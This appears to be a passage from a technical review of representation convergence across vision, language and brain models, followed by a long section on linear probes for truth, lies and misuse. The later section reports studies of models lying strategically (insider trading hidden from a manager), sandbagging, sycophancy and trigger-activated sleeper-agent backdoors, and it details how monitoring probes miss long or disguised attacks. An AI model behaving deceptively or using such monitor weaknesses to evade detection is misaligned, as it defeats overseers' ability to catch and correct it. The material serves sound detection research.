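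Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models using the ten nearest neighbours of each of 1,000 photographs. Models that did well on more of 19 classification tasks were more similar to each other than weak models were. However, many of the 78 were small networks trained on dozens of different datasets, some of them synthetic, so differences in training data may explain part of this difference in similarity.

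Their second experiment compared vision models with language models. They took 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions and gave the images to the vision models and the captions to the language models. They then measured how much the neighbours overlapped for every pair of layers, and reported the highest value for each pair of models. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those of the vision models. Overlap was higher for CLIP, a vision model trained with captions, and fell when CLIP was trained further on image classification.

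The highest overlap was about 0.16, meaning that on average 1.6 of an image's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its caption. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours for a single pair of layers, so the agreement is real but far from complete. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of convergence. Training on more tasks leaves fewer representations that work for all of them. Larger networks are more likely to reach the best representation if there is one. Training also favours simple solutions, which may keep large networks from settling on needlessly complicated representations of their own. The paper's experiments can't separate these causes because they use existing models, which differ in several of these respects at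 once.

Huh and colleagues also derive convergence mathematically for an idealised world. They consider networks that learn to tell things that occur near each other from random pairs. In the ideal case, the dot product of two representations is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If each occurs in 1 per cent of scenes and both occur in 0.1 per cent, the ratio is 10. If every event corresponded to exactly one image and exactly one text, these ratios would be the same for images and texts, and so would the dot products. Karkada and colleagues' explanation of the circle of months also starts from how often things occur together.

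As a test, Huh and colleagues counted how often pairs of colours appear within a few pixels of each other in photographs. An arrangement of colours based on these counts roughly matched those from language models and human perception. But images and texts don't correspond one to one, because a caption leaves out most of what a photograph shows, and no photograph can convey a sentence like "I believe in the freedom of speech". More detailed captions increased the overlap between the representations of language and vision models, as expected if missing information limits it.

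### Correcting for size

Larger models can appear to have more similar representations even when those representations have nothing in common. Gröger and colleagues identify two reasons, wider layers and more layers.

Width affects CKA through each input's dot product with itself. If representations have d independent random coordinates with variance 1, a vector's dot product with itself is about d, while its dot product with another vector is typically about √d in size. As d grows, the diagonal entries in the table of dot products become much larger than the rest, whatever the network, so two tables look similar even if the representations are unrelated. With n inputs, the CKA of two such unrelated representations is about d/(n + d). For 1,024 inputs, this gives 0.5 at a width of 1,024 and 0.8 at a width of 4,096.

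Researchers often compare two networks by reporting the best match among all pairs of layers, which inflates the score just as choosing a probe's best layer by its test score does. The inflation is greater for deeper models because they have more pairs to choose from. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs, and two 48-layer models have 2,304.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling:

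1. Randomly reassign the captions to the images, using the same reassignment at every layer.
2. Recompute all the layer scores and keep the highest.
3. Repeat this several hundred times and take the value c that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled results exceed.
4. Convert the real score s into (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if this is negative.

For example, if s is 0.5 and c is 0.4, the corrected score is 0.17. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models from the Platonic experiment and correlated the scores with the language models' ability.

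| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA without self-similarity | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The Procrustes score measures how closely one set of points fits the other after the best possible rotation. Gröger and colleagues computed it for a smaller set of models.)

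After correction, all 204 pairs were still more similar than chance, by both CKA and nearest neighbours, but the increase in CKA with ability mostly disappeared. A weaker trend in CKA may still exist, because the remaining correlation is 0.45 and the 204 pairs contain only 12 language models.

The correction barely affects Huh and colleagues' main measurement, because they used nearest neighbours. They had tried CKA first, found only a very weak trend, and chose a less strict measure. The correction does more to weaken claims that whole representation spaces are converging. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" version of the hypothesis, in which networks converge only on which inputs are close to each other.

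They also claim that the distances between neighbouring inputs don't match across networks. They base this on a version of CKA that gives weight only to very close pairs, which showed no agreement for many of the models after correction. This test is weak because, with such a narrow range, almost every input may count as similar only to itself, leaving hardly any distances to compare.

### Neighbours, distances and global structure

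CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap differ in two ways. CKA covers all pairs of inputs, while the overlap covers only close pairs. CKA also depends on numerical similarities, while the overlap depends only on which inputs are neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that Gröger and colleagues' comparison can't show which difference matters.

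They therefore built a global measure that ignores distances. For each network, they found the *minimum spanning tree*, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n points with the smallest total length. They then counted the links that two networks' trees share. This overlap also generally rose with model ability on the same 204 pairs, with the same correction. Its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968.

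You and colleagues conclude that convergence extends to global structure. But a minimum spanning tree links every point to its nearest neighbour (if no distances are tied). Each link can do this for at most two points, so at least half of the tree's links are nearest-neighbour links. The new measure therefore partly repeats the old one, which may explain the very high correlation. Comparing only the other links would test global convergence better.

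Their evidence about distances is stronger. They kept the same shared neighbours and links but gave each a weight

exp(−|log D_X − log D_Y| / τ)

where D_X and D_Y are the distances in the two networks, after rescaling, and τ sets the tolerance. With τ = 0.1, a pair whose distances differ by 10 per cent gets a weight of 0.39. The average nearest-neighbour score then fell to 39 per cent of its original value and the tree score to 35 per cent. At τ = 0.01, both fell to about 6 per cent. Any such penalty lowers the scores, but the increase with model ability weakened too, which the penalty alone doesn't require. The same happened with video and text.

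### Translating between spaces without matched examples

If we know which vectors in two spaces belong to the same inputs, translating from one space to the other is an ordinary regression problem. *Unpaired translation* is done without this information, which is possible if the shapes of the two spaces match closely enough. For example, if the same three towns are at distances 3, 4 and 5 from each other on one unlabelled map and 6, 8 and 10 on another, we can match the towns by comparing the distances. We couldn't do this if the towns formed an equilateral triangle, because all the distances would be the same.

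According to *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026), recent work has translated between embedding spaces using their geometry alone. The paper calls this the strong Platonic representation hypothesis and asks whether it also holds for recordings of different people's brains. *Representing Beauty* (2025) points out that translation without paired examples implies more than matching local neighbourhoods, since the overall geometry of the two spaces must share enough information to align them.

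Translation may need only approximate distances, which would explain how it can succeed even though the networks agree only weakly on distances. In the example of the towns, a map with distances 6, 9 and 10 would still give the right match. Successful translation therefore doesn't show that two networks have the same geometry. Success also depends on the inputs, because a symmetrical set of points is hard to match however similar the networks are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) likewise argues that the models alone are unlikely to explain how well representations align, and notes that researchers don't agree on what representations are converging to.

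### Comparing language models with brains

If networks converge because they model the same world, their representations might also resemble those in the brain. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviews 25 studies that used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow.

In 22 of these studies, researchers fit an *encoding model*. A person reads, hears or watches something in the scanner, and the network processes the same material. The researchers then fit a linear map from the network's activation vectors to the response at each location in the brain. The correlation between predicted and measured responses is the *brain score*. Because blood flow lags behind brain activity, many studies allow for delays of about 2 to 8 seconds. A few studies instead use RSA, which doesn't need a fitted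 map.

A brain score measures how well a network's activations predict brain recordings, but not the reverse, so the activations may contain much that the recordings don't. Simple properties such as word length might also account for part of a high score. To check this, some researchers first predict the brain responses from a baseline, such as word-level properties, and then test whether the network explains any of what remains. Merlin and Toneva found that some alignment in language regions persisted after they controlled for word-level information and for how well the model predicted the next word.

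The evidence that larger models are more brain-like is less secure. Antonello and colleagues found that prediction of brain activity improved with the logarithm of model size, and two other groups also reported better scores for larger models. But larger models usually have longer activation vectors, which give the linear map more inputs. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture and width, the advantage of size shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words scored almost as well as models trained on billions.

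López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that the studies support the hypothesis, although neither size nor prediction performance fully accounts for the alignment. Lin and colleagues' control is a reason for more caution, because it addresses the same effect of width that inflates CKA. The Platonic hypothesis predicts that training models for more tasks should make them more brain-like, but size complicates the evidence here too. Aw and colleagues reported that training models to follow many kinds of instructions raised alignment by an average of 6 per cent, but Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit when they controlled for model size.

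## Probes for truth, deception and misuse

A language model can write a false statement even when a probe can decode the correct answer from its activations. The model may be imitating a common misconception, or its instructions may give it a reason to lie. Researchers have trained probes to detect such cases, and Google has deployed related probes that flag harmful requests to its Gemini models.

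### Looking for truth without labels

Truth is harder to label than tense, because people can't correctly label questions they can't answer. If they label a popular mistake as true, the probe learns the mistake. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) therefore looked for truth without labels. Their method, *contrast-consistent search*, relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to the same question.

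1. Write each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and record an activation vector for each version.
2. Subtract the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. Otherwise the probe could simply detect which word comes last.
3. Train a linear probe to give the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising the average of

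[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. Two probabilities of 0.5 would satisfy it, so the second term pushes the smaller probability towards zero. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The probe's final answer is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which for the first pair is 0.85 in favour of "Yes". A probe that reverses every answer can have an equally low loss, so the method doesn't determine which side means "true". In their tests, Burns and colleagues used whichever reading gave the higher accuracy.

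Over ten datasets and five models, the probes had an average accuracy of 71.2 per cent. Asking the models directly, and correcting for bias towards one answer, gave 67.2 per cent, and logistic regression trained with labels gave 83.7. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This lowered UnifiedQA's accuracy from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1 to 83.8. The misleading examples had little effect on most of the other models, so the evidence that the probe can be right when the output is wrong comes mainly from one model.

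### Why consistency does not single out truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that this loss does not favour truth over other properties. For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as having an even number of letters, a probe can give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the property holds, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so a probe that answers "Yes" to exactly the questions with an even number of letters has zero loss.

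The theorem doesn't show that a linear probe can learn this. The probe would have to detect whether the property matches the answer at the end of the text, which is a version of exclusive or. A linear probe can do that only if the network has already computed the match. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments show that the activations sometimes contain the result of that computation.

Researchers gave the language model Chinchilla film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to each prompt. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to 50 per cent. In many of the 50 runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights, contrast-consistent search separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt said that a character, Alice, thought the review was positive or negative, and the probes learned Alice's opinion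 instead of the review's sentiment. One model further trained to follow instructions showed this effect as clearly only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion emphatically.

A simpler method, taking the first principal component of the differences within pairs, is about 97 to 98 per cent as effective as contrast-consistent search, according to an analysis by Emmons that Farquhar and colleagues cite. Most of the effectiveness therefore seems to come from the paired texts, and the probe finds whatever varies most between them once step 2 has removed the final word. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) reaches the same conclusion. On ordinary data the most prominent difference is often truth, as the original accuracies suggest, but someone without labels can't check whether it is.

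### Editing the truth direction

Marks and Tegmark used labels, and tested whether their truth directions affect what LLaMA-2 says. Each prompt contained two Spanish translations marked TRUE or FALSE, then a third for the model to judge. They added a probe's direction to the activations at the end of the third statement, scaled so that by the probe's own measure it would turn the average false statement into the average true one. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE). The effect of the edit on false statements is

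(D_edited − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

If D is −0.6 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.59 for the false statements after the edit, the effect is 1.19/1.4 = 0.85. An effect of 1 means that the edit makes the model call false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. For true statements, Marks and Tegmark subtracted the direction and measured the shift towards false.

| Training data and probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
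|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations, contrast-consistent search | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Likely and unlikely text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

A direction learned from statements about cities changes how the model classifies translations of Spanish words as true or false, which is good evidence for a representation that covers both topics. But the direction in the last row was learned from likely and unlikely text rather than true and false statements, and its effect on false statements is almost as large. Truth correlates at 0.95 with the probability the 70B model gives these translations, so the test can't separate truth from probability well. Repeating the edits on negated translations, where the correlation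 is −0.89, would be more informative.

### Why probes fail on the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann found that earlier truth probes, trained only on affirmative statements, failed on negated ones. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions. They model an activation vector as

h ≈ μ + τ·t_G + τ·p·t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The vector t_G points from false to true in both cases. The vector t_P does so for affirmative statements and points the opposite way for negated ones.

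A difference-of-means probe trained on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the step from false to true points along t_G − t_P. The probe's score therefore changes in proportion to

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²

If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe can't distinguish true negated statements from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe labels the true ones false and the false ones true. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

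Bürger and colleagues studied layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, where true and false statements were furthest apart. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) repeated the analysis at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers t_G accounted for more than t_P. As the formula predicts, a probe trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" ranked almost every false negated statement above every true one from layer 4 to layer 10 (AUROC near 0), but transferred well in the middle layers. Testing on new affirmative statements alone would not have revealed the problem, because the probe's scores on them were near-perfect from layer 4 onwards.

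*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) compares Llama models of increasing ability and proposes that success on negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. It counts any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar for a detector. Marks and Tegmark's results also suggest that the model matters. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false "larger than" statements separated along the opposite direction from "smaller than" statements, while in the 70B version both kinds separated along the same direction.

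### Truth, belief and common opinion

Suppose a model has learned from its training text that the colour red enrages bulls. The claim is false, but many people believe it, and the model may rely on it when it writes about bulls. A probe for truth should label the claim false, while a probe for the model's beliefs or for common opinion should label it true. All three probes would label "Paris is in France" true, so accuracy on such statements can't show which of them a researcher has trained. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their data don't separate truth from what people commonly believe.

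If the model has a fact wrong, its activations may contain nothing that would correct the error. For lie detection, belief is a better target than truth, because a lie contradicts what the speaker believes.

Poulis and colleagues report that Schouten and colleagues (2025) found that a premise placed before a statement can shift a truth probe's output. The probe may detect whether a statement fits the text before it, or the model may represent what a character would believe, as in the experiment with Alice. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) builds on the view that language models infer what kind of person would have written a text, including whether that person is truthful.

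*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) applies truth probes to role-playing models, using falsehoods that people of another era believed. It notes that the probes may track coherence or likelihood instead of belief. However, a probe that separates claims people of that era believed from claims they considered false is nearly orthogonal to the truth probe. The model can therefore represent whether a character endorses a claim separately from whether the claim is true.

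### Harder statements

Truth directions are less reliable when checking a statement takes several steps. Poulis and colleagues compared facts about cities with sums such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48" and with statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. Probes could decode the truth of the city facts from early to middle layers, but that of the sums and counts only from later ones. One counting task, which behaved like the city facts, listed only two cities and claimed that both were in the same country, so the model could check each city separately without counting.

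Transfer between tasks also fell as the number of steps grew. Telling the model to judge whether each statement was correct changed the probes' directions and could improve their transfer to simple facts. A truth direction thus depends on the layer, the kind of task and the prompt. Poulis and colleagues also cite Bao and colleagues (2025), whose truth directions transferred well across simple logical changes but less well to broad tests of general knowledge.

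In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) varied the kind of truth instead of the difficulty. The five kinds were truth by definition, facts about the world, logical truth, truth within a work of fiction, and moral judgements. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one kind transferred well to the other four. These results are compatible with those of Poulis and colleagues, because statements like "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" take little computation to check.

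Ying and colleagues predicted how well a probe would transfer from

(w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

where w_A is the probe's weight vector, w_B is that of a probe trained on the new kind of statement, and Σ is the covariance of the new activations. This measure accounted for 98 per cent of the variance in transfer scores, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The high figure is less surprising than it looks, because the formula is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the new data. The second probe is nearly perfect there, so any probe whose scores correlate with it must do well too. The ordinary cosine does worse because it gives equal weight to thousands of dimensions along which the activations hardly vary.

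### From falsehood to deception

*How to Catch an AI Liar* (2023) defines lying as outputting a false statement despite knowing the truth in a demonstrable sense. By this definition, an honest mistake isn't a lie. A truth probe could in principle tell the two apart, because the model's activations should represent a lie as false and an honest mistake as true. The probe would miss deception that uses only true statements, such as an answer that leaves out an important fact.

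Bürger and colleagues tested their truth probe on role-play scenarios from that paper. In one, the model plays an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and a buyer asks about bugs. Each of the 26 scenarios has a second version in which the model has no reason to lie. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave four replies to each of the 52 prompts, and one of the researchers sorted the 208 replies by hand into clear lies, clear truths and the rest.

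The probe was trained only on simple statements, but it correctly classified 93.8 per cent of the 49 clear lies and 55 clear truths. A difference-of-means probe reached 90.5 per cent, logistic regression 79 per cent and contrast-consistent search 73 per cent. The test used only these clear cases, about half of the replies, so accuracy in ordinary conversation would probably be lower. The prompt also mentions the termites, so a probe that detects contradictions with earlier text could do well without detecting lies.

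*How to Catch an AI Liar* presents a detector that uses a model's answers instead of its activations. After a suspected lie, the detector asks the model a fixed set of unrelated yes-or-no questions and classifies the answers with logistic regression. It was trained on GPT-3.5 instructed to lie, but it also worked on other models and on lies told to please the user. It is a useful baseline for any lie-detecting probe.

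### Lies that truth probes miss

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception, in which a model lies in pursuit of a goal. In a well-known scenario by Scheurer and colleagues, a model trades shares on an insider tip and then tells its manager that the decision came from market analysis. Another scenario tests for *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on an evaluation. Ying and colleagues report that such probes had generalised well across several of these scenarios, but that both the earlier probes and ones they trained themselves failed on two new datasets, with an AUROC of about 0.55.

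For one of these datasets, Ying and colleagues asked the model science questions, then asked again after introducing the user as an expert who favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the reply as a *sycophantic* lie. This label is questionable because a model that defers to someone with a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its estimate of the right answer. If so, a probe for belief should not flag the reply as a lie.

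For the other dataset, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user would expect falsehoods, and labelled true statements as lies. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements. It often ranked true and false statements backwards, as one would expect if it had partly learned factual truth with the labels reversed. Failure on this dataset is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe can recognise truth.

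A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones, and that training on a single kind of truth doesn't recover it. But the probe could also be a sum of specific directions, each relevant only to its own kind of data. Their interventions don't rule this out. Pushing activations along the specific directions made the model more confident in correct answers, while pushing along the general direction made it slightly worse.

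Additional training can also change a representation so that an existing probe works less well. Probes trained on factual, logical, fictional and definitional truth detected sycophantic answers with an AUROC of 0.74 in Llama-3.3-70B's base model, but only 0.62 in the version trained to act as a chat assistant.

### Hidden behaviour that researchers put there

Some tests use models that researchers have trained to deceive. Hubinger and colleagues (2024) built "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt, and found that the hidden behaviour survived safety training. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic reported that linear probes could predict when these models would misbehave, with an AUROC above 0.99.

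This result shows that a probe can reveal behaviour that tests miss because they lack the trigger, provided that the probe is run on activations once the trigger appears. However, the backdoor may be unusually easy to detect, because training that ties one trigger to one drastic change in behaviour may produce two widely separated groups of activations. Deception that developed gradually, in pursuit of many different goals, might not leave such a clear signal. The result therefore doesn't establish how well probes would detect deception that nobody had trained in on purpose.

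### What a detector needs

A detector only needs the concept to be decodable on the inputs it will be used on. The probe's score has to go up when the model lies or when a request is harmful, even if the network doesn't use the direction the probe reads. So Ying and colleagues' general direction may be useful for detecting falsehoods even though steering along it doesn't help the model answer correctly.

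Evidence that the model uses the direction a probe reads can still help in choosing a probe, because a direction that produces the deceptive output is less likely to reflect a confound in the probe's training data. In practice, tests on new kinds of input matter more.

### Probes on live traffic

Companies that offer language models want to stop people from using them for cyberattacks and similar harm. Checking every request with a second language model works fairly well, but can double the cost if that model is as capable as the first. A probe is cheaper because it reads activations that the main model computes anyway. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, describes probes that detect when requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash seek help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google has since deployed. Cunningham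 and colleagues at Anthropic had already found that probes were a promising and cheap way to detect misuse.

Probes trained on short prompts often failed on long ones. Kramár and colleagues hid harmful requests in prompts filled with code. Their harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows five classifiers' rates of false alarms and missed attacks.

| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks | Missed attacks over several turns |
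|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% |
| Attention probe, highest token | 1.9% | 44.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% | 2.7% |
| Attention probe, rolling windows | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with a prompt | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% |

The linear probe averages its scores over all tokens, so a harmful request of 100 tokens contributes only one part in 9,000 to the average of a 900,000-token prompt. An attention probe learns which tokens to weight more heavily:

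score = Σ exp(q·y_j)(v·y_j) / Σ exp(q·y_j)

Here y_j is the activation at token j after a small neural network has processed it, and the probe learns q and v. The real probes sum several such scores. With enough harmless tokens, even small weights on them together outweigh the weights on the harmful tokens.

Taking the highest score of any token avoids dilution but causes false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above the cut-off, and tokens are independent, a prompt of 900,000 harmless tokens has a 59 per cent chance of causing a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues therefore took weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and used the highest one. This prevents the rest of the prompt from diluting a short harmful passage and reduces the influence of any single token.

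An attention probe trained on long prompts did slightly better overall. But the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens don't fit into the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

Harmless questions about security caused far more false alarms than ordinary traffic. A request to explain how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, for example, resembles a request for help with an attack. The rolling-window probe wrongly flagged 6.7 per cent of short, harmless security prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1 per cent. The probe also missed 42 per cent of disguised attacks. Kramár and colleagues say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt.

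The paper compares the classifiers overall by combining all their error rates, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. The rolling-window probe had a combined error of 2.64 per cent, compared with 2.04 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The paper says in places that its best probes outperform the language models, but these figures support only the claim that they are comparable. The probe did, however, cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language model.

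The best results came from a *cascade*, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. Passing about 8 per cent of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower combined error than either classifier alone. Cascades could outperform Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost, though the error bars are wide.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a probe flags 90 per cent of harmful requests and 1 per cent of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 90 of the 10,089 flags, or 0.9 per cent, are correct.

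Blocking every flagged request would therefore affect about 111 harmless requests for each harmful one. The same probe is useful as the first stage of a cascade, because a language model or a person then has to check only about 1 per cent of the traffic. If the second check catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests it receives and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones, and its errors are independent of the probe's, 81 harmful and about 100 harmless requests remain flagged, so almost half of the flags are correct. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, since both checks can misclassify a question about a famous breach.

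A probe with a high AUROC can still miss many harmful requests when false alarms must be rare. Suppose the probe's scores follow Gaussian distributions with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests, and the AUROC is 0.99. If the cut-off is set so that 1 per cent of harmless requests raise an alarm, the probe detects 83 per cent of harmful requests. If only 1 harmless request in 10,000 may raise an alarm, it detects 33 per cent. The AUROC doesn't reflect this drop because it averages the detection rate over all false-alarm rates, including those too high for a monitor of rare events.

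Small changes in input format matter more there. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that a truth probe trained on plain text kept its direction when statements appeared in a chat format, but its scores shifted by a constant. A constant shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, but it changes the false-alarm rate if the cut-off stays fixed. In the Gaussian example, raising every score by half a standard deviation increases that rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 6 in 10,000. The cut-off therefore has to be set using data in the format in which the probe will run.

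If the probe detects 90 per cent of harmful requests, it can flag only about 0.009 per cent of harmless ones for half its flags to be correct. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the false alarm rate is that low takes about 33,000 harmless requests, even if the probe flags none of them.
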